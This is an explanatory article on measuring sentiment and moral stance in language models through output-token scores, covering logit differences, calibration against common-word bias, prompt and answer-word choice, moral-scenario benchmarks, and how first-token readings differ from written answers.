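# Measuring concepts such as sentiment and moral stance in a language model through its output words

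## The parts of a language model that a measurement uses

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It calculates these probabilities in many steps, using lists of numbers that aren't labelled with concepts such as "negative" or "morally wrong". The last step turns a list of numbers into scores for words, and researchers use these scores to measure concepts because people know what the words mean. For example, they give a model a restaurant review, compare the scores of "good" and "bad" as the next word, and treat the difference as a measurement of sentiment, which is how favourable or unfavourable something is. They try to measure moral stance the same way, using pairs such as "acceptable" and "wrong".

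Anyone who can run a model and see its scores can use the method without further training. Its results are easy to misread, because the same gap between two scores might reflect the tone of the review, the tone of the text likely to follow it, or something people are inclined to call the model's own opinion.

### From text to hidden states

A measurement through output words is strictly a measurement through output tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, the model used in the experiments in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A common word like "good" usually has its own token, but rarer words are split into pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism", where the visible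 piece may be just "photo", which could belong to many other words.

The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. It also needs information about the order of the tokens. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), older designs add a position vector at this point, while most recent models encode position later, inside the attention step. Either way, the model now has one vector at each token position, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at one position after one layer is called the hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

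Each layer adds to the hidden states in two ways. The first is through attention heads, which move information between positions. To update the last position of a review, a head compares the hidden state there with the hidden states at all positions up to and including it, and gives each position a weight so that the weights sum to one. The head then multiplies each of these hidden states by a learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the hidden state at the last position. A word such as "cold" can therefore affect the model's prediction twenty tokens later.

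The other addition comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The longer list is often four times the length of the hidden state, according to *Formulation*, a set of university course notes (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each entry in the longer list as a pattern detector. The better the hidden state matches the pattern, the more of that entry's vector the block adds.

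Current models vary the insides of both components. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, replaces the single feed-forward block with a "mixture of experts". In the standard design the bookkeeping is simple:

final hidden state = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all feed-forward blocks

Because this is a plain sum, a researcher can also ask how much each component contributed to the score of a word.

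### From the final hidden state to a logit difference

The measurement depends on the model's last step, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The model has a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, with one vector for every token. To score a token, it multiplies the final hidden state by that token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. This score is called a logit and can be any number, positive or negative. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) likewise writes a word's score as the last hidden state times the word's column of the matrix.

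A function called softmax then converts logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total over the whole vocabulary:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The arithmetic can be shown with a toy model whose hidden states have three numbers, rather than the thousands in a real model. Suppose the model has processed a negative restaurant review that breaks off at "Overall, the food was", and the final hidden state at the last token is (1.0, −2.0, 0.5).

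| Token | Its vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Share of the pair's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (0.2, 1.0, 0) | 0.2 − 2.0 + 0 = −1.8 | 0.165 | 1.8% |
| "bad" | (0.2, −1.0, 0) | 0.2 + 2.0 + 0 = 2.2 | 9.025 | 98.2% |

The sentiment score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad", or −1.8 − 2.2 = −4.0. The score is negative when "bad" is more probable, positive when "good" is more probable, and zero when the two words are equally probable. Since *e* to the power of 4 is about 55, a score of −4.0 means that "bad" is about 55 times as probable as "good".

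The logit difference is used instead of the probability of "good" because that probability also depends on unrelated tokens. Softmax divides by a total that includes every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the other tokens in the toy vocabulary contribute 90.8 to the total, which brings it to about 100. Then "bad" has a probability of 9% and "good" has a probability of 0.17%. If the review had stopped at a place where "delicious" or "cold" fitted better, both probabilities would have been lower, with no change in their ratio. The total cancels when one compares two tokens, so the logit difference would still be −4.0. However, the difference doesn't show whether the model was likely to produce either word.

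In the toy example, both word vectors begin with 0.2, so the first number of the hidden state raises both logits equally and does not affect the difference between them. The same is true of anything that makes "good" and "bad" more likely together, such as a sentence that calls for an adjective. The third number of the hidden state, 0.5, is multiplied by zero in both vectors, so it affects neither logit. It might encode something about the restaurant, or even about sentiment, but comparing these two words would not reveal it.

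The toy example leaves out normalisation. Real models rescale the hidden state before each block and again before the unembedding matrix to keep the numbers in a workable range. Barez and colleagues also omit this step from their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it is close to a simple rescaling, with learned parts that can be folded into neighbouring matrices. Llama 2 divides the hidden state by the typical size of its entries and then applies learned weights. Folding those weights into the unembedding matrix leaves only a positive factor, which would change the size of the −4.0 but not its sign.

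### What counts as a concept and as a measurement

A concept here, as defined by Park, Choe and Veitch, is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. Language is a concept because a sentence can go from English to French and keep its meaning. Grammatical or social gender is also a concept, because "king" can become "queen" and stay royal. Two words that differ only in the concept of interest form a counterfactual pair. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model's output should change when only one concept changes. After "He is my", changing only male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

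Under this definition, the researcher chooses the concept. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the speaker describes concepts as things that people can articulate and vary, and says they need no special status inside the model. Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and allow that a model may hold some concepts for which no human word exists. The first definition suits measurement through output words better, because this method can measure only concepts that somebody has named.

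Sentiment fits the definition fairly well, because a writer can change a review from hostile to glowing while keeping the restaurant, the dishes and the length the same. Moral stance fits less well, because it is hard to change an act from wrong to acceptable without also changing who gets hurt, whether a law forbids it, or how unpleasant the description sounds.

Measuring a concept means computing a number that should rise and fall with the concept and stay about the same when other things change. We can test both properties. If the toy score of −4.0 measures sentiment, it should turn positive when the review becomes a rave, and hardly change when the restaurant becomes a hotel. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a good example of such a test. The researchers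 gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a cheerful user who had taken Tylenol and felt great, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, a score for "terrified" rose with the dangerous dose, although the wording stayed just as cheerful. A score that only counted gloomy words would not have risen.

### Three meanings of "the model's sentiment"

The user in the Tylenol message is happy but the situation is alarming, so it is also unclear whose fear the score measured. People use "the model's sentiment" to mean at least three different things.

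Sentiment in a language model can mean the sentiment of the text, the sentiment of the continuation that the model predicts, or a view that someone attributes to the model, as when somebody reports that a chatbot disapproves of lying. In the toy example, the first two coincide because an angry review normally stays angry. They differ when the restaurant owner's reply comes next, because the text is hostile but the likely continuation is an apology. The third is separate from both, since a model that completes a bad review with "bad" has predicted what a customer would write and need not hold any view of the restaurant itself.

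Output scores measure only the model's predicted continuation. They reflect the sentiment of the input text only if the continuation has the same sentiment, so the prompt has to ensure that it does.

Sofroniew and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the distinction matters in a real model. For each of 171 emotion words, they averaged hidden states over stories in which a character feels that emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave one direction per emotion, and a hidden state's score for an emotion is how far it points along that direction. They then wrote eight messages to which a sensible assistant would respond in a different mood from the user's, such as an excited announcement that the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They took scores at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last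 token before the reply. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The scores at the colon were better predictors of the reply's emotional tone, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message.

The researchers used only eight messages and picked them to make user and assistant diverge, so 0.11 is not an estimate of how far the readings differ in everyday conversation. The result does show that two hidden states a few tokens apart, in the same conversation and scored with the same directions, can give different readings, so a report that omits the token position is incomplete.

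The same study includes a measurement that comes close to capturing the view attributed to the model. The researchers listed 64 activities and asked Claude which of two it would prefer, (A) or (B). They started the reply with an opening bracket and compared the logits of "A" and "B" as the next token. After all 4,032 ordered pairs, they computed a rating for each activity, of the kind used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings was rated 583. The ratings form an orderly set of preferences, and they come from answer words that have no sentiment of their own. Calling these preferences the model's view is a further inference, because a view should stay the same when the question is reworded and when the conversation moves on.

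The study found little evidence that the model keeps a lasting record of a speaker's emotion. The emotion scores followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current phrase, and the model used much the same directions for the user, the assistant and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The researchers then trained a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotion, including emotions that the speaker hid. It chose among 15 emotions and was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with about 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with hardly any emotional content, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data. They did not rule out that the model stores a lasting state less directly and retrieves it through attention when needed. One score at one token is weak evidence for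 claims about what a model feels or believes.

### Three places to take a reading

The output is the most direct place to measure a concept, because the logit difference there is part of the model's actual prediction and needs no extra apparatus. The measurement is limited for the same reason, since a hidden state may well contain information about sentiment that the next word does not show. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined prompts that call for a simple one-token answer and found that the variation closest to the prediction occupied fewer than ten effective dimensions, within a much larger background of other variation.

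Researchers can also decode the hidden states of earlier layers as words. Methods that do this are called lenses, and the simplest applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. This shows at which depth a preference for "bad" appears. Depth matters for sentiment in particular because someone who measures at too early a layer would mistake "not happy" for happy. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in early layers an emotion word produces a similar score whether it follows "feeling" or "not feeling", and that the score for the negated phrase falls close to zero only in later layers.

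The remaining place to measure is also a hidden state, but with a probe instead of word scores. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states with known labels, for example reviews with their star ratings. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses*, also course notes, that a probe needs labels and separate training for each layer, while a lens reuses the model's own output step. But a probe can use any part of the hidden state. In the toy example, it could put weight on the third number, which does not affect the score of either "good" or "bad".

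A probe can learn a coincidence in its training texts instead of the intended concept. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that if French texts happened to be mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to respond to French, whereas a direction that comes from word pairs like "king" and "queen" would not pick up the coincidence. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, and Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it.

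## Choosing the prompt and the answer words

The negative restaurant review stopped at "Overall, the food was", so the next word could be "good" or "bad". Real reviews usually end with a full stop. The most likely next tokens are then words that start a new sentence, such as "The" or "I", which don't indicate sentiment. To measure sentiment from the output, a researcher first has to add a prompt that an answer word can complete, and then choose which answer words' scores to compare.

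### From a review to an unfinished sentence

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) begin with a crude test, comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" after a film review. The smiling face should be more likely after a favourable review, but both faces are rare compared with "The". They therefore append "This movie is" to every review and compare the probabilities of adjectives such as "good", "interesting" and "boring". The same method applies to other classification tasks. For news articles, they append "This article is about" and use words such as "sports" and "business".

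The appended words also keep the continuation in the reviewer's voice, so that the score reflects the sentiment of the review.

### When next-word probabilities are enough

Saunshi and colleagues wanted to explain why training a model to predict the next word also makes it useful for sorting texts. Their explanation tells us when a measurement through output words should work. Give every word in the vocabulary a weight, which is positive for approving words, negative for disapproving words and zero for the rest. A review then gets the score

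score = sum over all words of (weight of the word × its probability after the review)

The simplest case gives "good" a weight of +1 and "bad" a weight of −1. The score is then the difference between their probabilities instead of their logits, but the sign is the same. A stronger word such as "amazing" can have a larger weight than "good".

We judge a set of weights by its loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. One loss that the theory allows is the hinge loss, which is zero if a favourable review scores at least 1 or an unfavourable review scores at most −1, and rises by one for each unit by which the score misses that threshold. A score of zero for every review therefore gives a loss of 1. Suppose that after a favourable review "good" has a probability of 15% and "bad" has 5%. Weights of +1 and −1 give a score of 0.1 and a loss of 0.9, even though "good" is more probable, while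 weights of +10 and −10 give a score of 1 and a loss of zero. The weights have to be larger when the answer words are less probable.

A classification task is "(τ, B)-natural" if some set of weights on the true next-word probabilities, none larger than B in size, gives an average loss of τ or less. The true probabilities are those of the distribution that the training text comes from, which no model matches exactly. Saunshi and colleagues argue informally that τ is at most four times the error rate of the best possible classifier, so it is small when reviews are unambiguous. They also argue that B is about one divided by the total probability of the words that reveal the answer, or about 5 if that total is 20%.

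A real model only approximates the true probabilities. Training lowers its cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Let ε (epsilon) be the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value. The theorem states that on a (τ, B)-natural task, some set of weights on the model's own probabilities achieves

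loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε ÷ γ)

The number γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the training text covers the task. It is 1 if the reviews have the same distribution as the training text, and 0.001 if they make up a thousandth of it.

The proof has three steps:

1. Changing a score by some amount changes the loss by no more than that amount. The extra loss from using the model's probabilities is therefore at most the typical error in the score, measured as a root mean square over the reviews.
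2. In the worst case the model makes all its errors on reviews. The mean squared error on reviews is then at most 1/γ times the mean squared error on all training text.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far two probability distributions can differ when their cross-entropies are close. It bounds the mean squared error on all text by 2B²ε.

Because of the square root, ε must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the second term. The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. With B = 5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term is about 0.71. With γ = 0.001 it is about 22, which is useless, since scoring every review zero gives a loss of only 1. Saunshi and colleagues call this a worst-case bound and prove a tighter one for models whose errors are spread more evenly over different kinds of text. The theorem is more useful as advice to choose a concept on which people would agree,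 a prompt that makes the answer words probable, and texts like those in the training data.

A second theorem concerns the average of the vectors in the unembedding matrix, with each vector weighted by the probability of its word. This average has only as many numbers as the hidden state, and the same bound holds for a linear classifier on it, with two changes. First, the word weights must be a linear function of the word vectors, which is plausible if synonyms have similar vectors. Second, ε is now the shortfall against the best model that uses the same unembedding matrix. Extending the result to the hidden state requires a further assumption, that the average is a linear function of the hidden state. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the average's squared length unexplained, depending on the texts. The theory therefore gives a reason to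 expect that linear classifiers can read sentiment from hidden states, but it doesn't fully explain how well they do so in practice.

The square root also appears in experiments. Saunshi and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture on film and product reviews and saved copies during training. As the cross-entropy fell, the loss on a sentiment task roughly followed a square-root curve.

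### One pair of words or many

Saunshi and colleagues then tested small sets of words on the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). They used single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. Their longer list had the two faces and twelve adjectives: "great", "charming", "flawed", "classic", "interesting", "boring", "sad", "happy", "terrible", "fantastic", "exciting" and "strong".

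| What the classifier could use | Accuracy without a prompt | Accuracy with "This movie is" |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of ":)" and ":(" | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Probabilities of the 14 listed items | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| 768 random mixtures of all word probabilities | 67.5% | 76.4% |
| The final hidden state (768 numbers) | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| The whole model, retrained on the task | 91.4% | 92.3% |

A few well-chosen words thus recover most of what a classifier can get from the hidden state, and much more than random mixtures do. However, the researchers fitted the weights to thousands of labelled reviews, so these figures show how much information about sentiment the word probabilities contain, not how well "good minus bad" would do without training. The two faces also do no better than a classifier that only counts words and word pairs in the review, without a language model, which gets 80.9%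 on the same task.

The best pair depends on the prompt. Without a prompt, "positive" and "negative" scored 74.9% on SST, worse than the faces. After "The sentiment is", they scored 80.8% and did better than the faces. Few people write "positive" straight after a review, but it is a natural way to finish "The sentiment is".

A single pair is easy to interpret, especially if it is a counterfactual pair whose words differ only in the concept, and researchers can also combine several such pairs into a direction for the concept. But one pair captures only a small part of what a reviewer might write. Suppose that after "This movie is" a model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

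| Approving words | Probability | Disapproving words | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 12% | "bad" | 5% |
| "good" | 4% | "terrible" | 5% |
| | | "boring" | 5% |
| | | "awful" | 5% |
| Total | 16% | Total | 20% |

The pair "great" and "bad" gives a logit difference of ln(12 ÷ 5) = +0.88, which looks like approval. The totals for positive and negative words give ln(16 ÷ 20) = −0.22, which is mild disapproval. The pair misleads because the negative probability is spread over more words than the positive probability. The logit difference cancels the effect of unrelated tokens, but not of synonyms that take probability from only one side.

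Adding the probabilities on each side fixes this. Averaging the logits on each side instead would keep the score a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, but it would give a rare synonym as much weight as a common one. Longer lists also have a drawback, because each word brings its own meaning. An excellent film can be "sad", and a "classic" story may be dull. Saunshi and colleagues could find the right weight for "sad" by fitting it to labelled reviews, but a researcher without such reviews has to guess it.

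Spelling also creates variants. In many vocabularies, "good" with a space in front, "good" without one, and "Good" are three different tokens. After a prompt that ends in "is", the version with the space is the one to measure, but if the prompt ends in a space, the likely token changes. Saunshi and colleagues included each word both with and without the space, and dropped any that took more than one token. Dropping multi-token words matters for moral terms, which tend to be long. If a vocabulary splits "impermissible" after "im", the first token could also begin "important", so its score is a poor measure of moral stance.

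Some likely continuations, such as the "a", "very" and "not" that Saunshi and colleagues mention, don't show which answer the model favors. "Not" is a particular problem for moral stance. After "Lying to a friend is", much of the probability of a disapproving answer may go to "not", followed by "acceptable" or "okay". Comparing "acceptable" with "wrong" at the first position misses that probability. The total probability of the answer words is also worth checking, because if it is only 1%, the score describes continuations that the model would produce about once in a hundred tries.

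### Words that are frequent anyway

Even with a good list, some words start with an advantage. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different ways of expressing one idea split the probability between them, and the rarer forms get little of it. When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", another name for the same country, "Canada" had the higher probability.

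Their remedy is to divide the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral text that contains only the end of the prompt:

corrected score of an answer = probability after the full prompt ÷ probability after the neutral text

The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It measures how much the review raised the probability of the word, rather than how common the word is in that kind of sentence. On SST, with no labelled examples in the prompt, scoring words this way raised the accuracy of the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 54.5% to 80.0%, and that of the largest, with 175 billion, from 63.6% to 71.4%.

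Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, arrived at nearly the same correction from a different problem. They gave GPT-3 four labelled reviews as examples before the one to classify, and found that reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this to biases towards the label that was most frequent among the examples, the label that came last, and labels that are common words in general. When the only Negative example among four came last, nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

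These biases mostly shift all the scores by a similar amount, so one can measure the shift and remove it. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with one Negative and one Positive example, and put "N/A" where the review should go. GPT-3 assigned Positive a probability of 61.8%, rather than the 50% expected without bias.

Here is the correction for a single review. Suppose the same prompt gives 58% Positive and 42% Negative for a lukewarm review.

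| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the review | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Share for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Review ÷ "N/A" | 0.939 | 1.099 |
| Corrected share | 46% | 54% |

The correction changes the review's score from mildly positive to mildly negative. In logits, the correction is a subtraction. The logit difference is ln(0.580 ÷ 0.420) = 0.32 for the review and ln(0.618 ÷ 0.382) = 0.48 for "N/A", so the corrected score is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16. For two one-token answers, the method of Holtzman and colleagues uses the same subtraction and differs only in the choice of neutral text.

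The subtraction removes the same amount from every review that uses the prompt, so it moves the zero point without changing the ranking of the reviews. It therefore matters when calling a review positive or a model approving, but not when comparing two texts under the same prompt. This is a good reason to use minimal pairs, where the offset cancels without any neutral text.

How much it helps to correct for common words depends on the model and the prompt. With four examples in the prompt, Zhao and colleagues raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's mean accuracy on SST from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the largest model's only from 93.6% to 94.3%. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats, and their correction raised the average accuracy at every model size. Even with the correction, the largest model's accuracy varied between formats with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a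 bad prompt can still give poor results.

The neutral text can also introduce bias. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy on SST was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the neutral text, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. To be safer, they averaged over three neutral inputs. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case in which "N/A" fails. If the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the two match perfectly and the model leans towards "yes". The seemingly neutral phrase "Doing something is" can cause a similar problem in moral prompts, because people may write it mostly when they're about to criticise or encourage someone.

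Default words also differ between current models, so a correction made for one model can't be reused for another. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report that Alibaba's large Qwen3 model gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". On the first prompt, a large Llama 3.1 model from Meta gave "apple" 0.01%, and its most likely word was "Cloud", at 18%.

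### Scoring actions in moral scenarios

A sentence that one adjective completes is harder to write for moral stance, because whether an action is right depends on the alternatives. One solution is to describe a situation with two possible actions and measure which one the model picks. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did this with 28 models, using scenarios built around ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action was clearly better, for example braking for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. Another 680 high-ambiguity scenarios had no clearly better action, for example when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die.

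They define the action likelihood as the total probability of all replies that express a choice of that action. In principle, this handles synonyms and spelling variants, because "A", "I would choose A" and a restatement of the action all count. But nobody can list every such reply, and several companies didn't reveal token probabilities. The researchers therefore estimated the likelihood by sampling written replies, using rules to match each one to an action, and counting how often each action was chosen.

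They asked about each scenario with six prompts, made from three templates with the two actions in both orders. The templates asked the model to answer A or B, to repeat its preferred action, or to say whether it preferred the first action to the second. They estimated each likelihood from 30 replies for clear scenarios (five per prompt) and 60 for ambiguous ones (ten per prompt).

An average over the six forms can't distinguish a model that always picks whichever action comes first from one that chooses at random, because both pick each action half the time. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the model's uncertainty within a single question form and how well the forms agree with each other. The model that always picks the first action is certain within each form but inconsistent between forms, while the random model is uncertain but consistent.

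In the clear scenarios, most models gave a high likelihood to the commonsense action, and the exceptions were mainly the smallest models. OpenAI's small models were certain but inconsistent, since their choices changed with the order of the options and the template. Some widespread failures involved games and sport, where at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball, dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck, or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

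In the ambiguous scenarios most models were uncertain, as one would hope. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, favored one action over the other by about 80 to 20 on average. The answers of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had correlations of at least 0.75 with each other, but at most 0.28 with those of the open models. All four, for example, chose the option of refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement, but they didn't test it.

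Two details limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The prompts told some models not to reply that they were language models and couldn't answer moral questions. And where a model gave no valid answer to a question form, the researchers set the likelihood to 0.5, so a refusal looks the same as a real tie. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) later measured the same baseline on newer models and found that all of them preferred the action labelled 1, in both handwritten and generated scenarios. Since the label doesn't make an action any better, either the writers of the scenarios tended to list one kind of action first or the models responded to the label. We can't tell which from an overall preference for "action 1".

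### Token scores against written answers

Many surveys of models label the options A, B and C, compare the scores of these letters as the first token of the reply, and record the highest-scoring letter as the model's answer. Scherrer and colleagues avoided this shortcut. It works if the reply would begin with a letter, but chat models often begin with "Sure" or a refusal.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They asked six chat models 414 opinion-poll questions on public issues, each ten times with the options shuffled, and compared the highest-scoring letter with the option the model chose in its written reply. They labelled the replies with a trained classifier that agreed with human labels 99% of the time. For Llama 2, the letter and the reply differed in 66.2% of cases with the smallest model and 13.3% with the largest.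 Refusals caused many of these mismatches, but far from all.

Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the disagreement for five of the six models. Disagreement was higher with an example of the format than with the strict instruction, also for five of the six. The example happened to end in "Answer: C", and the first-token method then picked C for about 85% of the questions to the largest Llama 2, while the model's written replies were spread more evenly. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of bias in GPT-3.

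Taking a model's answer from its scores for the answer letters works poorly on moral questions. The smallest Llama 2 refused every question in the moral scenarios section of a standard knowledge test. The scores still produced an answer to each question, because one of the four letters always scores highest.

Written answers were also more stable than first-token answers. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, the written answer changed less in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) confirmed this with more kinds of rewording. It found one exception, a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers mostly agreed and were about equally stable.

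Researchers can make the token score match what the model would write next by writing the start of its reply. The Anthropic researchers did this by supplying an opening bracket before comparing "A" and "B". But without that start, the model might have declined to answer the question.

Written answers have their own weaknesses. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire with 62 statements to agree or disagree with and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts that forced a choice. Without such a prompt, all ten models tested in the paper often declined to choose. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. In 100 invalid replies that the researchers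 read, the model argued for both sides 63 times and refused to engage only 6 times.

Forcing models to choose didn't produce stable answers either. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the question that differed by a word or so. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than the test's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so rewording the question changed their precise positions but not their general direction. The answers changed again when the researchers let models write freely. The researchers recommend making claims about particular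 uses of a model rather than about its values in general.

Researchers still use forced choices. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same test because the test makes large comparisons practical. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. It appropriately presents its results as positions on this test, not as open-ended political reasoning.

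The disagreement rates that Wang and colleagues found are for models from 2023 and shouldn't be quoted for current ones, but the underlying problem remains. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a moral questionnaire to six open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and two versions of Qwen3. The questionnaire has 30 items, six for each of five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and respondents rate each item from 1 to 6. The researchers took each model's scores for the tokens "1" to "6", converted them into probabilities that sum to one, and used the probability-weighted average as the answer. One Norwegian model almost always gave "1" until they ended the prompt with "Svar:" ("Answer:").

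Some models had averages close to those of 1,282 Norwegian respondents even though their answers did not depend on the content of the questions. A model that gave all six digits the same probability would average 3.5 per item, or 21 for six items, which is close to the Norwegian averages of 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity.

Andersen and Dichas checked for such models with two control items that have obvious answers, one low and one high. Three of the six models failed. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's probability of passing the control items fell from 99% to 30%, which suggests that its answers followed the digits rather than their meaning. Gemma 4 and the larger Qwen3 passed with both scales, but reversing the scale cut their measured distance from the Norwegian average by about half. The researchers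 couldn't tell which result was closer to the truth and reported a midpoint. These are small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

In larger models, a token score can also disagree with the written answer because of where in the model it is taken. Lederman and Mahowald added a concept's vector to the hidden states of two models with 235 and 405 billion parameters, and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. The written answer was often no, but when the researchers decoded the middle layers as words, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without the injection. Later layers lowered it again. For Qwen3, they also turned off the option to reason in writing before answering. With that option on, the first output token begins the reasoning, so a score taken there comes before most of the computation that leads to the answer.

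Researchers who want to know what users will read should look at the model's written answers. The token score is the right quantity for studying how hidden states lead to a prediction, as long as nobody presents it as what the model would tell a user.

### Checks to demand

A reader who meets a published score for sentiment or moral stance should look for these:

- **The full prompt and the exact answer tokens**, including spaces and capitals, and a statement that the researchers fixed them before they saw the results. With enough candidate words, somebody can find a pair that gives almost any answer.
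- **The total probability of the answer words** at the position of the reading.
- **The score for several neutral texts.** If they disagree about the zero point by more than the effect in question, only comparisons under the same prompt are safe.
- **A second set of answer words**, chosen independently. For moral stance this should include pairs other than "right" and "wrong", which also mean correct and incorrect. Adding the cue word "morally" to the prompt is a further variation to try.
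- **Swapped options, reversed scales and about ten rewordings**, with the spread of the results printed next to the main figure.
- **Control items with obvious answers.** A model that doesn't condemn hitting the pedestrian isn't giving usable readings on euthanasia.
- **A sample of written answers for the same items**, with refusals and two-sided replies counted separately instead of entered as 0.5.

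## Turning word pairs into a direction for a concept

The toy restaurant review scored −4.0 with "good" and "bad". A second pair, such as "excellent" and "terrible", will probably give a different score, so a researcher needs to know whether both pairs measure the same property of the hidden state. They do if the step from the vector for "bad" to the vector for "good" points in the same direction as the step from "terrible" to "excellent". That shared direction can then represent the concept.

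The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It goes back to older word vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Park, Choe and Veitch point out that people have used the phrase for three claims: that the differences within word pairs are parallel, that a linear formula can read the concept from a hidden state, and that adding a vector to a hidden state can change one concept and leave the others alone. They work out how these claims are connected at the model's last step.

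### Two pairs with the same direction

The toy model also has vectors for "excellent" (−0.4, 0.8, 0) and "terrible" (−0.4, −0.8, 0). The hidden state is still (1.0, −2.0, 0.5), so the logits are −0.4 − 1.6 = −2.0 for "excellent" and −0.4 + 1.6 = 1.2 for "terrible".

| Pair | Difference between the vectors | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "good" minus "bad" | (0, 2.0, 0) | −4.0 |
| "excellent" minus "terrible" | (0, 1.6, 0) | −3.2 |

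The two differences are 2.0 and 1.6 times (0, 1, 0). The hidden state's dot product with (0, 1, 0) is −2.0, so its dot products with the two differences are −4.0 and −3.2.

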